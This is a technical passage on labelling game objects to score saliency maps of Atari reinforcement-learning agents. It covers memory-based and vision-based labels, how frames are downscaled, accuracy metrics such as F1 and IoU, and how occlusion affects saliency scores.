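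The same purpose explains why AtariARI doesn't supply object sizes. Either the raw byte or the screen column can serve as the label when testing whether a network has stored the ball's position, as long as each byte value corresponds to one column. Drawing a mask requires the actual column and the object's width and height. Beylier and colleagues used AtariARI to help extract the coordinates of moving objects from the memory of their four Atari games, and labelled static objects by their fixed screen positions. They must have added the sizes of the moving objects themselves.

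A copy of the AtariARI instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open software, includes a sample from the start of a Ms. Pac-Man game. Ms. Pac-Man is at column 88, row 98, and each ghost has its own named coordinates. The names should still distinguish the ghosts when all four turn blue, whereas colour would not. The sample also lists a fruit at column 0, row 0, but no fruit is on the screen that early, so the zeros are placeholders. A program that drew a box at every listed position would label the top left corner as fruit.

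### Searching the bytes without the code

OCAtari's memory mode relies less on disassembled code. The OCAtari documentation lists scripts called "Find Correlation", "Causative RAM" and "Alter RAM while playing", whose names describe the procedure fairly well. First, the vision mode tracks the objects during play while the program saves all 128 bytes of RAM at every frame. The program then computes the correlation between each byte and each object's column and row. A byte that rises and falls with the ball's row is a candidate for storing it.

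A byte that correlates with an object's position is only a candidate for that position's label, because bytes can be correlated for other reasons. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the byte for the paddle's row also correlates with the ball's row. Changing the byte during play shows which object it belongs to. If the paddle jumps and the ball doesn't, the byte belongs to the paddle. This intervention shows that the game uses the byte to place the paddle, but it doesn't show whether an agent uses the paddle to choose its actions.

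The last step is to find the formula that turns the byte into a screen position. In BeamRider, the player moves a ship left and right along the bottom of the screen. OCAtari's code for the game computes the ship's column as 1.5 times byte 41, rounded down, minus 115. The row is always 167. Byte values of 128, 129, 130 and 131 give columns 77, 78, 80 and 81, so the label skips column 79 and every third column before and after it. The ship may really skip those columns, or the formula may be an approximation that is sometimes one pixel off. Somebody would have to compare the labels with the picture to find out.

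In other games, the position has to be worked out from several bytes. In Atlantis, the player defends a city against enemy ships that cross the sky in four lanes, and OCAtari's code checks four neighbouring bytes, one per lane. If a byte isn't zero, its lane contains a ship. Lanes 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at pixel rows 82, 61, 40 and 19, so the lane number gives the ship's row. For one type of ship, the column is the lane's byte minus 7, minus a correction that comes from another byte and depends on the direction of flight.

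This would be hard to find by searching for correlations. No byte contains the ship's row, because the game needs only its lane. The column is easier to find, but the correction shifts it by different amounts at different times, so no single straight line relates the byte to the column. A person has to notice the pattern and write a rule for it.

The code for the player's missile in Atlantis still contains several disabled lines that calculate the missile's row with a correction of 7, 5 or 4 pixels, depending on how far up the screen it is. A separate function has replaced them. The developers seem to have adjusted the numbers until the boxes fitted the picture, found that no single correction worked everywhere, and started again. Memory labels depend on a good deal of handwritten interpretation, even though they look like they come straight from the game.

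Once the formulas are in place, the memory mode doesn't have to search the picture. It records each object's width and height and, according to OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode* documentation, its position at the previous step. A researcher can subtract the ball's previous position from its current one and store its speed as a number.

A program can turn a box from memory into an approximate mask by keeping only the pixels inside it that have the object's colour. A wall or score of the same colour elsewhere on the screen is outside the box, so it doesn't affect the mask. This method is most useful for irregular shapes such as ships and ghosts, whose boxes include a lot of background. It can't correct a box in the wrong place. Memory can also contain a position for an object that is invisible in the current frame, and a program that uses that position without checking it will label empty background.

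### Games that supply their own labels

Researchers who write the game themselves can read object positions directly, without searching for them or guessing formulas. *ToyBox*, which Atrey and colleagues used for their experiments, is a set of Atari games rewritten from scratch in the programming language Rust. According to *ToyBox* (2018), a user can export the complete state of a game at any time, including the object positions, then change it and restart the game from the changed state. Five months later, *Toybox* (2019) listed three games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders.

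Being able to change the state also helps with rare objects, such as the shots in Space Invaders. In a rewritten game, a researcher could add a shot to any frame and get its label too. But the frame might then show a situation the agent would never have reached by itself, and the agent's response may be untypical.

A rewritten game differs slightly from the original. The developers consider the two nearly indistinguishable on the screen, but write that matching the original physics bug for bug is nearly impossible because so much of an Atari game depends on the hardware and on tables of stored values. An agent trained on the original might therefore behave a little differently in the copy and produce different saliency maps, so it is safer to train the agent in the copy as well. This is easy because ToyBox can replace the usual emulator in existing training code, provided the frames go through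 the same processing. The findings then apply to agents that play ToyBox, which is good enough for comparing saliency methods but less so for explaining an agent that somebody else trained on the original game.

JAXAtari, a newer suite, rewrites Atari games in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, and includes the objects in the agent's observation. In JAXAtari's *Pong Environment* documentation, an object's record consists of a column, a row, a width and a height, which define a bounding box. The same program keeps the state and draws the picture, so the label should match the pixels unless the drawing code has a bug.

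Beylier and colleagues used a simpler method for their custom Pong, which they wrote with the game library Pygame. They gave each paddle and each ball its own colour and generated the labels from these colours. This is still a colour filter, but they chose the colours themselves, so they could avoid most of the problems that arise in Atari games. They also drew the game directly at 84 by 84 pixels, so the masks have the same resolution as the agent's input and don't need shrinking.

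The drawback is again that the game differs from the original. In custom Pong, the balls always move four pixels across and two pixels up or down per frame, while in the Atari version the ball's speed and angle change during a rally. Beylier and colleagues accepted these differences because they wanted to vary the rewards and the number of balls while keeping the pictures similar, which the original doesn't allow.

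The labels for the simulated arm come from a tool built into MuJoCo, a physics simulator. MuJoCo can render the same view twice, once with normal colours and lighting for the agent, and once with each shape filled in with its own identification number. The second image is a complete set of masks. Shadows and reflections don't affect it, which is a big advantage over a colour filter in a three-dimensional scene, where one object can appear in hundreds of shades. But a hand or a car consists of many shapes, so somebody still has to write a table that assigns each shape to an object, and must again decide how finely to divide the scene. Joint angles and muscle forces are easier to label because each needs only its position in the list of inputs.

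### From a memory byte to the agent's input

Labels from the console's memory refer to the full screen of 160 by 210 pixels, while the agent usually sees 84 by 84. According to the AtariARI instructions, the labels are meant for full-sized frames, and tests on shrunken frames won't be accurate. Scoring a saliency map at the agent's resolution therefore requires converting the labels first.

Suppose byte 41 in BeamRider has the value 128. The formula gives a column of 1.5 × 128 − 115 = 77, and the row is 167. OCAtari's box for the ship is 15 pixels wide and 13 tall, so it extends from 77 to 92 across and from 167 to 180 down. Shrinking the frame multiplies horizontal positions by 84/160 = 0.525 and vertical positions by 84/210 = 0.4:

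$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left} &= 77 \times 0.525 = 40.425 & \text{right} &= 92 \times 0.525 = 48.3\\
\text{top} &= 167 \times 0.4 = 66.8 & \text{bottom} &= 180 \times 0.4 = 72
\end{aligned}$$

The ship is now 7.875 pixels wide and 5.2 tall, and three of its four edges fall inside a pixel. The box covers 57.5% of the width of column 40, 30% of the width of column 48, and 20% of the height of row 66. Whoever makes the labels has to decide whether these partly covered pixels belong to the ship. They could include every pixel the box touches, only those at least half covered, or only those completely covered.

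For a large object, the choice is a matter of taste. For the ball in Pong, it can decide whether there is a label at all. The table gives the number of pixels in the mask under each rule, for the BeamRider ship and for a two-by-four ball with its corner at column 80, row 100, and then one column further right:

| Object | Any overlap | At least half covered | Completely covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
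| BeamRider ship | 54 | 40 | 35 |
| Pong ball at column 80 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pong ball at column 81 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the strictest rule, the ball has no pixels in the mask once it moves one column to the right. Any saliency on it then counts as background, and may count as ball again in the next frame. Under the most generous rule, the mask always has four pixels here, but the ball covers an area of only 1.68 pixels, so more than half of the mask is background. Two researchers could use the same bytes and saliency map and report quite different shares of saliency on the ball.

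A better solution is to keep the fractions by drawing the full-sized mask as an image, with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and shrinking it with the same averaging procedure as the game frame. For the ball at column 80, this gives four pixels with the values 1, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.03. Multiplying each pixel's saliency by its value and adding up the products gives the ball's share without any cut-off. Using the same procedure also guarantees that the label lines up with the input, even if the shrinking code handles edges in an unusual way.

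One can instead enlarge the saliency map to the size of the screen, as Greydanus and colleagues did for their videos. The labels then need no conversion. But enlarging the map can't restore detail that the agent never had, so some of the saliency that belongs to the ball appears beside it.

The factors 0.525 and 0.4 apply only if the code shrinks the whole frame to 84 by 84. The older procedure of Mnih and colleagues first shrinks the frame to 110 rows and then cuts out a square, so the vertical factor is 110/210, or about 0.524, and one has to subtract the number of rows cut off at the top. The BeamRider ship would then be 6.8 pixels tall instead of 5.2. The wrong factor produces no error message, just a plausible mask a few rows away from the ship. The simplest way to catch the mistake is to draw the mask over the agent's input.

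## How accurate the labels are

Drawing the mask over the agent's input shows when a label is several rows off, but checking thousands of frames for one-pixel errors this way is impractical. To measure accuracy, researchers compare the labels with a second set, called the reference, that they assume is correct. The result depends on how accurate the reference is and on the rule for deciding whether two labels refer to the same object.

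### Precision, recall and overlap

A label that matches an object in the reference is a true positive (TP). A label with no counterpart is a false positive (FP), such as a box drawn around AtariARI's placeholder fruit. An object in the reference that has no label is a false negative (FN). Three scores follow from these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

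Suppose the reference contains ten aliens, and a program labels nine objects as aliens, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 8/9 (89%), its recall is 8/10 (80%) and its F1 is 16/19 (84%). The template matching of Li, Sycara and Iyer had 100% precision but lower recall.

These scores count objects but don't measure how well each box fits. Intersection over union (IoU) does. It is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If two boxes of the same size have width $w$ and one is shifted $d$ pixels sideways from the other, with $d \le w$, their IoU is $(w-d)/(w+d)$.

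The Pong ball is two pixels wide and four tall. If its label is one pixel too far to the side, the label and the correct box share 4 pixels and together cover 12, so the IoU is 1/3. The same error gives an IoU of 0.6 for a paddle four pixels wide and 0.875 for the 15-pixel-wide BeamRider ship.

### Memory labels against vision labels

Delfosse and colleagues tested OCAtari's memory mode by having three agents play 500 frames: one that acted at random, a DQN, and C51, a DQN variant that predicts the whole distribution of the return instead of its average. They compared the memory labels with the vision labels and counted two labels as a match if their centres were less than 5 pixels apart. Using agents of different skill makes the test broader because they reach different situations. But even with a frame skip of four, 500 frames cover only about half a minute of play, so later levels would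 hardly appear.

The evaluation also included two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels. SPACE learns by compressing frames and reconstructing them, with separate codes for the objects and the background. SPOC is SPACE with extra training from *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (2022), which uses motion between frames and the assumption that objects don't suddenly appear or disappear.

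| Method | Works from | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCAtari, memory mode | emulator memory and handwritten formulas | 93.9% |
| SPOC | picture | 77.3% |
| SPACE | picture | 31.5% |

In Ms. Pac-Man, however, SPOC scored higher than the memory mode. This may be because SPOC uses the same picture as the reference, so the two can match in a frame where the memory holds an object that the game hasn't drawn.

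The 93.9% measures agreement between two automatic methods. The vision labels are called "ground truth" in the comments of OCAtari's *metrics utils*, the code that computes the scores, and the *OCAtari Poster* describes the vision mode as "slow but accurate". The vision mode may well be accurate, but the score doesn't measure agreement with masks that a person has checked.

The two methods can also share errors. The project's developers built both around the same kinds of object, so both miss anything the developers didn't think to list. The home bays that Li and colleagues missed in Frogger don't lower the F1 if the vision mode doesn't detect them either. The developers also used the vision labels to find the right bytes in memory. If a vision box was one pixel too far left, they could easily have adjusted the memory formula until it had the same error. When the two methods disagree because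 one object hides another or blinks, the memory label may be the correct one.

The labels could be checked by hand on a sample of frames. Drawing boxes around the ball and both paddles in 100 random Pong frames would take only 50 minutes, at ten seconds for each of the 300 boxes. If all 100 ball labels were right, the true error rate for the ball would very likely be below 3%, because a program that mislabels the ball in 3% of frames has only about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right.

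The overall F1 can also be high when a program fails to label the one object a study is about, because OCAtari adds up the counts for all objects before computing it. Pong has five objects including the two scores, so a program that labelled everything except the ball correctly would still get 8/9, or 89%. In a Space Invaders frame with 40 objects, a program that missed only the player would get 98.7%. The code also computes a separate F1 for each type of object, which is the figure to check before measuring saliency on a ball.

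### Repairs to Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OCAtari "does not reliably extract objects". In the paper's system, a language model writes many small programs that predict how objects in a game will move, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. The researchers tested it on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They write that they had to change OCAtari separately for every game, which made testing on the full set of Atari games infeasible.

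The corrected labels add objects that were in play but missing from the list, and fix bounding boxes that didn't touch when the objects interacted in the game. Many of the small programs depend on contact. For instance, one might set the player's vertical speed when the player touches a ladder. A one-pixel gap between the boxes is enough to break such a rule.

Delfosse and colleagues report an F1 of 99.5 to 100% for Montezuma's Revenge. This figure and the wrong boxes reported by Piriyakulkij and colleagues can both be right, because Delfosse and colleagues' list of object types for the game has no platforms or ladders, and a box can be a few pixels off and still pass the 5-pixel test. Piriyakulkij and colleagues don't say how many boxes were wrong or by how much, so their account doesn't provide a better estimate than the F1. But it does make it hard to accept the description of OCAtari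 in *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) as a reference with "zero detection error".

The repaired boxes fit the game's rules, as planning requires, but they aren't necessarily better for scoring saliency maps, which requires boxes that fit the picture. If a game registers a collision one pixel before two figures visibly meet, a box adjusted to fit the collision includes a strip of background.

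### Which box belongs to which object

To check the labels, OCAtari's code pairs labelled objects with reference objects of the same type. If there are several ghosts, for example, it computes the distance between every labelled ghost and every reference ghost, and picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. A pair less than 5 pixels apart is a true positive. A pair further apart counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative. Each unpaired ghost counts as one error.

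The code skips this search if either list has only one entry, and pairs that entry with the first one in the other list. This can only make the agreement look worse than it is. For example, if the memory mode finds one ghost at (50, 50) and the vision mode finds two, at (100, 80) and (50, 50) in that order, the code pairs the memory ghost with the wrong vision ghost and gives an F1 of 0, while the best pairing gives 67%.

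The average IoU can overstate the labels' accuracy because the code includes only pairs of boxes that overlap. If the ball's label is exact in five frames and four pixels to the side in another five, the F1 for the ball is 100% and its average IoU is 1, even though half the labels contain no part of the ball. The code lists objects without an overlapping partner separately, so a careful user would notice the errors.

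Many studies of object detection use overlap instead of distance to decide what counts as a match. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025), which looks for objects in driving scenes, reports an F1 of this kind, with 0.5 as the usual minimum IoU. The two rules disagree most about very small and very large objects:

| Object | Sideways error | IoU | Centres under 5 pixels apart | IoU at least 0.5 |
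| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, 2 pixels wide | 1 pixel | 0.33 | match | miss |
| Ball, 2 pixels wide | 4 pixels | 0 | match | miss |
| Paddle, 4 pixels wide | 1 pixel | 0.60 | match | match |
| Platform, 128 pixels wide | 5 pixels | 0.92 | miss | match |

The distance rule accepts a ball label that contains no ball and rejects a platform label that is 96% platform. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for models that take both pictures and text, uses an even looser rule. In Pong, it gives full credit for any ball position within a radius of 10, and partial credit that shrinks with distance beyond that. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can roughly locate the ball, but too loose to check a mask.

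Mask scores also depend on whether one region may match several objects. If a program merges two adjacent ghosts of equal size into one region, that region has an IoU of 0.5 with each ghost. The "mean best overlap" takes the best region for each ghost and gives 0.5, while a rule that lets each region match only one ghost gives 0.25. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025) reports both kinds of score and calls mean IoU the strictest of its measures. Scores that compare pixels across the whole picture are worse for this purpose. They favour large objects, as *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR* points out, so a Pong ball would barely affect them.

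### What one pixel does to a saliency score

Suppose a sharp saliency map has 100 units of saliency, with 16 on the ball (2 per pixel) and none on the pixels right around it. With a correct label, the ball's measured share is 16%. If the label is one pixel to the side, the share falls to 8%, and at two pixels it is zero. In a frame where the label is four pixels off, the detection score is perfect, but the measured saliency on the ball is zero.

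A blurry map is much less sensitive to misplaced labels. If the bright patch around the ball is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of five pixels, a label two pixels off loses only about 8% of the ball's saliency. Inaccurate labels therefore lower the scores of sharp maps more than those of blurry ones, which could reverse a comparison between saliency methods. Beylier and colleagues' comparison on custom Pong avoids this because its labels come from the colours the game draws. With labels from an Atari game's memory, it would be worth checking the ball's boxes by hand first, because averaging over more frames won't help if the formula is off by the same amount every time.

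Shrinking the frame to 84 by 84 makes the result depend on the rule for partly covered pixels as well. Take the ball at column 80, row 100, and a label that puts it at column 81. On the full screen their IoU is 1/3, but after shrinking it can be anything from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Pixels in correct mask | Pixels in shifted mask | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any overlap | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| At least half covered | 2 | 1 | 0 |
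| Completely covered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fractions kept | 1.68 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

The error disappears under the first rule because both masks contain the same four pixels, but under the second rule the masks have no pixel in common. Masks that keep the fractions have the same IoU as the full-sized boxes, when IoU is calculated as the sum of the smaller values at each pixel divided by the sum of the larger ones. Unless the mask keeps the fractions, accuracy measured on the full screen is a poor guide to the accuracy of the mask used in a saliency score.

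### Newer detectors

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) combined SPACE and the motion training with a program that sorts the detected objects into types, and scored the combination against OCAtari on the moving objects of three games. F1 was highest in Boxing. It was slightly lower in Pong because the detector often missed the ball, and lowest in Skiing, partly because the program classified many trees as the player.

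In Pong, an agent trained on the detected objects scored 16.8, compared with 17.4 with OCAtari's objects. In Boxing, the scores were 65.0 and 93.0, a much larger loss, even though Boxing had the better F1. F1 was therefore a poor guide to whether the labels were good enough for training agents. Small position errors may matter more in Boxing, where a punch has to land.

Baghel and Chopra asked three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 to list the objects in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They used 100 frames per game, chosen to include hard cases such as a ball near a corner. Claude 4 Sonnet had an F1 of 71.5% and an IoU of 0.53, compared with 18.9% and 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.4% and 0.13 for GPT-4o. Newer models may do considerably better. Enlarging the frames from 160 by 210 to 1280 by 720 helped Claude a lot, even though it adds no detail. Claude's F1 rose from 28% to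 58% in Pong, from 31% to 71% in Breakout and from 35% to 75% in Space Invaders.

In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) marked the key objects in a handful of frames per Atari game and used two segmentation models, Cutie and SAM2, to track them through play. They judged that the models could consistently find every object that matters for decisions in 13 of 26 games, including Pong and Seaquest, but not in the other 13, which include Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man. This classification covers each game as a whole, so it doesn't show which objects the models lost or how well the masks fitted.

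*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) used Segment Anything to measure how much of an agent's attention falls on each object. The paper found that detectors trained on photographs did poorly on games and that bounding boxes were too coarse. Segment Anything generated the masks, and the researchers discarded those that received little of the agent's attention and named the rest by hand. Someone naming the masks will probably notice a bad one, but not an object that Segment Anything never outlined.

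## Objects that overlap or hide one another

When one game figure passes in front of another, it covers some of the other figure's pixels. This is called occlusion, and there are two ways to label the figure behind. A visible label marks only the pixels that still show the figure, while a full-extent label marks every pixel it would fill if nothing were in front of it. The two labels are identical for an unobstructed object, but a completely hidden object has only a full-extent label.

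### Visible and full-extent labels

OCAtari's vision mode labels only the visible part of an object, because its colour filter can find only pixels that show the object's colour. Suppose one sprite (a small picture the console draws for a figure) covers the left half of another, and both are 8 by 8 pixels. The vision mode draws a box of 4 by 8 pixels around the half that still shows. If something narrow covers the middle of the sprite instead, the filter finds two separate patches and may report two objects.

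The memory mode doesn't rely on the picture, so it can still return the full 8 by 8 box. In Fishing Derby, for example, it detects objects hidden behind others. This works in a given game only if the handwritten code keeps the hidden object on the list.

The usual accuracy test barely distinguishes the two kinds of label. In the example, the centres of the visible box and the full box are only two pixels apart, well within the 5-pixel limit, so the boxes count as a match although their IoU is 0.5. Even when only one column of the sprite is visible, the centres are just 3.5 pixels apart. The results differ only when the sprite disappears completely, because the test then counts the memory label as a false positive.

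Visible labels are usually better for scoring a saliency map, because the map gives a number to each pixel, and a pixel that shows the front sprite shows nothing of the one behind it. Full-extent labels suit questions about the game, such as how far a ghost is from Ms. Pac-Man. They also suit tests of whether a network has stored an object's position internally, because a ghost's position doesn't change when something passes in front of it. The visible label would make the half-covered sprite seem to have moved two pixels to the right.

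If the two sprites have different colours, a researcher can store both labels, the full box from memory and the colour-filtered mask inside it. The visible fraction, here 0.5, is the number of visible pixels divided by the number in an uncovered sprite. Recording this fraction for every object lets the researcher decide later which frames to use.

### Dividing the shared pixels

With full-extent labels, some pixels belong to two objects, so scoring a saliency map requires a rule for those pixels. The same two sprites share a strip of 4 by 8 pixels, so together they cover 64 + 64 − 32 = 96 pixels. A map with one unit on each of these pixels contains 96 units.

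| Shared pixels go to | Front sprite | Rear sprite | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the front sprite | 64 | 32 | 96 |
| both sprites | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| each sprite, half and half | 48 | 48 | 96 |

Giving the strip to the front sprite is the same as using visible labels. Splitting it evenly between the two sprites preserves the total but gives the rear sprite 16 units from pixels that don't show it. Giving the whole strip to both sprites counts its 32 units twice.

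Dividing by the larger sum gives each sprite 50%, the same as an equal split, but it lowers the share of any third object. Suppose a third object elsewhere on the screen has 32 units, which brings the map's total to 128. If the front sprite gets the strip, or the two sprites split it, the third object has 25% of the saliency. If both sprites get the whole strip, the sum is 160 and the third object has only 20%, because the other two overlap. Beylier and colleagues' formula adds up the saliency on each object's pixels separately, so it would count pixels twice in the same way if they allowed objects to share them.

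The file format can determine how overlaps are labelled without anybody noticing. Blüml and colleagues gave agents two kinds of picture that show each object's class. In their "class masks", each object's box has a shade that stands for its class. A pixel can have only one shade, so where boxes of different classes overlap, one class overwrites the other. Their "planes" format has a separate black-and-white picture for each class, so a pixel can be white in both the ghost picture and the Ms. Pac-Man picture. This makes it a good format for full-extent labels, though two overlapping ghosts still merge into one white patch unless each ghost has its own plane.

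In Ms. Pac-Man, agents scored about 7,188 with planes and 4,549 with class masks. Overlaps may explain some of the difference, because figures constantly meet in the maze, but separate planes may also be easier for a network to use than the shades in a class mask. In River Raid, agents scored slightly higher with class masks (8,160) than with planes (7,954).

For solid sprites, the shared pixels should normally go to the sprite in front, so a program first has to find out which one that is. Despite its name, OCAtari's "is_on_top" function only checks whether two objects overlap. Comparing the colour of the overlapping strip with the colour of each sprite usually shows which is in front. If both sprites are the same colour, one can score the map with the strip assigned to each sprite in turn and report the range, which in this example is 32 to 64 units for each sprite.

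Crediting the wrong object distorts the profile more when labels are detailed. When Beylier and colleagues replaced randomly chosen labels with other labels in their car-parking simulation, the profile changed more at the finest level of detail than at the coarser ones. Mistakes caused by overlaps, however, always involve objects that meet often, so they aren't random and don't average out over many frames.

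### A ghost that is completely hidden

Suppose a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man passes behind a piece of fruit of the same size, so that no pixel of the current frame shows the ghost. The agent turns away because it saw the ghost coming in earlier frames, and the fruit doesn't affect its decision.

In a frame where the ghost is completely hidden, a faithful saliency map is dark at the ghost's position, because changing those pixels would not change the agent's decision. A full-extent label still marks 64 pixels there as "ghost", so the ghost's score is zero. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the map is bad or that the agent hasn't noticed the ghost. A label that covers only visible pixels is empty here, so the ghost has no score for this frame. The frame should then be left out of the ghost's average, because counting it as zero would repeat the mistake.

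If the object in front is a second ghost, and the agent does react to that one, the full-extent label causes the opposite error by assigning the front ghost's saliency to the hidden ghost.

If the agent receives a stack of frames, a map may highlight the hidden ghost in an earlier one. Other maps can't highlight it at all. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, for example, changes only the current frame, not the memory layer that holds information from earlier ones. They tested that memory separately by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. This test can show when the memory matters, but it can't link the result to a ghost because the memory has no pixels to label.

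### Leaving out frames with overlaps

Beylier and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping a four-frame input only if every object on the list is present, no objects overlap and the input is unique. The last condition stops copies of the same scene from filling the dataset.

For each game, they built a fixed dataset from 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents, each with a different random seed. They took three inputs from each agent and reduced the resulting 60 to 50. They used the same 50 inputs for every algorithm and training stage, so any change in the attention profile had to come from the network, not the scene. They also tried datasets of 5 to 200 inputs. The exact shares depended on the number of inputs, but the overall pattern was similar even with small datasets.

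With a fixed dataset, an agent may be tested on scenes it would rarely reach. Beylier and colleagues therefore compared a fixed dataset for Breakout with data collected afresh at each analysis. The profiles developed in much the same way and ended up alike. With both kinds of data, the bricks ended up with a large share for DQN and for QR-DQN, a variant that estimates the distribution of possible returns. For these two algorithms, the shares of the ball and the bricks differed between the two kinds of data partway through training, at around one million and four million steps.

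This is decent evidence that the Breakout results weren't an artifact of the fixed dataset. It isn't evidence about overlaps, because the fresh data had to meet the same three conditions. Breakout is also an easy case because only the ball and paddle move. Ms. Pac-Man would have been a harder test.

In custom Pong and the MuJoCo simulations, a program that applies the no-overlap rule has to use the objects' positions and sizes, because comparing their masks won't reveal an overlap. The Pong labels come from a colour map, and the MuJoCo labels come from a picture in which each pixel has a single identification number. Masks made in either way never share a pixel, even when a thumb covers half of a joystick. Bounding boxes can show an overlap where there is none, because their empty corners can overlap while the figures inside them are apart.

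### What the no-overlap rule removes

The rule excludes many of the moments when something happens in a game. The console's graphics chip registers a collision when two objects occupy the same pixel, so a game that relies on this registers a hit only when objects overlap. A ghost has to overlap Ms. Pac-Man to catch her, and she has to overlap a fruit to eat it. In the version of custom Pong that rewards the agent for hitting the second ball, that ball flies through the opponent's paddle, so the rule excludes those moments too.

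How many scenes a rule against overlapping objects removes depends partly on how the objects are labelled and listed. If the label for the Breakout wall is a fixed rectangle, a ball flying through a tunnel counts as overlapping the bricks even though it is in empty space. The rule would then remove the scenes in which the agent benefits from tunnelling. Similarly, the rule removes a scene in which two ghosts cross paths if each ghost has its own label, but not if the object list has a single entry for "ghosts".

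Stacking frames increases the number of inputs that the rule removes. Suppose the ball in Pong takes 20 observations to travel from one paddle to the other and overlaps a paddle in one of them. With four frames per stack, that frame appears in four successive inputs. If the rule applies to every frame in a stack, it removes 4 of the 20 inputs, the one at contact and the three after it. It keeps the inputs from the ball's approach, when the agent has to decide where to put its paddle.

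The rule removes the largest share of frames from crowded scenes, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of objects. Five objects form 10 pairs and 20 objects form 190. If each pair overlapped in 1% of frames, independently of the others, the rule would keep about 90% of the frames with five objects but only 15% of those with 20. Real games can lose fewer frames than this, since some objects, such as aliens that march in formation, never overlap one another. Still, the remaining frames will tend to be those in which the objects are spread out.

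Whether the results carry over to the missing frames depends on the claim. Suppose the rule removes 20% of all inputs, and the ball's average share of the saliency in the rest is 30%. If every input counts equally, the ball's average over all inputs is between 24% (no saliency on the ball in any missing input) and 44% (all of it on the ball). Beylier and colleagues found a large difference in Breakout, with about 60% of the saliency on the bricks for DQN and 20% for A2C and PPO. If the rule removed 20% of the inputs there, DQN's average would still be higher, at least 48% compared with at most 36% for the other two. The order could reverse only if the rule removed more than about 29% of the inputs.

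The dataset contains no frames in which a ghost is catching Ms. Pac-Man, so it can't support claims about what an agent responds to at those moments. Guessing from scenes without overlap would be risky, since the agent's situation is very different when a ghost is on top of it. Collecting a second dataset of overlapping scenes and scoring it separately with visible labels would be more informative.

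### Objects that are close together

Two objects can share saliency without sharing any pixels. The blur mask of Greydanus and colleagues has a standard deviation of five pixels (a variance of 25). When its centre is $d$ pixels from the ball, it still blurs the ball with a strength of

$$M(d) = e^{-d^2/50}$$

At a distance of three pixels, the strength is 84% of its maximum.

Saliency is half the squared change in the network's outputs. If that change is proportional to the strength of the blur on the ball, saliency falls off as $e^{-d^2/25}$, where $d$ is the distance in pixels from the ball to the centre of the blur. On the 80-by-80 input, the Pong ball is one pixel wide and two tall, and a paddle is two wide and eight tall. The table shows how much of the ball's saliency ends up on a paddle level with the ball when the agent ignores the paddle completely. One unit is the saliency of a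 blur centred on the ball.

| Distance from ball to near side of paddle | Saliency on ball | Saliency on paddle | Paddle's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 pixels | 1.98 | 8.07 | 80% |
| 6 pixels | 1.98 | 2.49 | 56% |
| 10 pixels | 1.98 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 15 pixels | 1.98 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.1% |

At three pixels, the paddle has four times as much saliency as the ball, although the agent isn't using the paddle. The paddle covers 16 pixels and the ball only two, so more of the blurry patch falls on the paddle. The brightest point on the map is on the ball, but the paddle would rank first by total saliency. In practice the saliency spreads somewhat wider, because Greydanus and colleagues tested only every fifth pixel and enlarged the result.

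Other blurry maps have similar problems. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues found that SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share of the saliency for A2C and PPO agents than the other three methods did. They suggest that saliency from the ball or the score display may have spread into the bricks, and that SmoothGrad's averaging then amplified it. The no-overlap rule can't prevent this, since a ball one pixel below the bricks still satisfies it.

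A stricter rule could require a minimum distance between objects. A minimum of ten pixels would reduce the paddle's false share in the example to 8%. But the paddles in Pong are only about 60 pixels apart at this resolution, so excluding ten pixels in front of each would remove about a third of the ball's path. It would also remove some of the most interesting frames. In the memory test of Greydanus and colleagues, the policy was most sensitive just before the ball reached the paddle, in both Pong and Breakout. They caution that the policy may be sensitive to any change at that point, but that is still a reason to study those frames, preferably with a sharper map.

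### Drawing the objects one at a time

Researchers can study overlaps and near misses, rather than discard them, in games that render each frame from a list of objects. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes one such suite, apparently JAXAtari under a new name. A program can change a game's state between steps, and a separate renderer turns the state into an image.

A researcher could have the renderer draw a ghost alone to get its full-extent mask, then compare this with the complete frame to see which pixels remain visible. Both masks would be exact, and the researcher would know which object is in front. They could also move the ghost towards a fruit one pixel at a time and watch how the saliency on each object changes before and during the overlap.

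Redrawing the frame also helps with object saliency maps, which Li, Sycara and Iyer computed by painting over an object with the background colour. When two sprites overlap, painting over the rear sprite's full box also erases part of the front sprite, and painting over the front sprite leaves part of the rear one missing. If the game instead removes the front sprite from its state and redraws the frame, the rear sprite appears whole.

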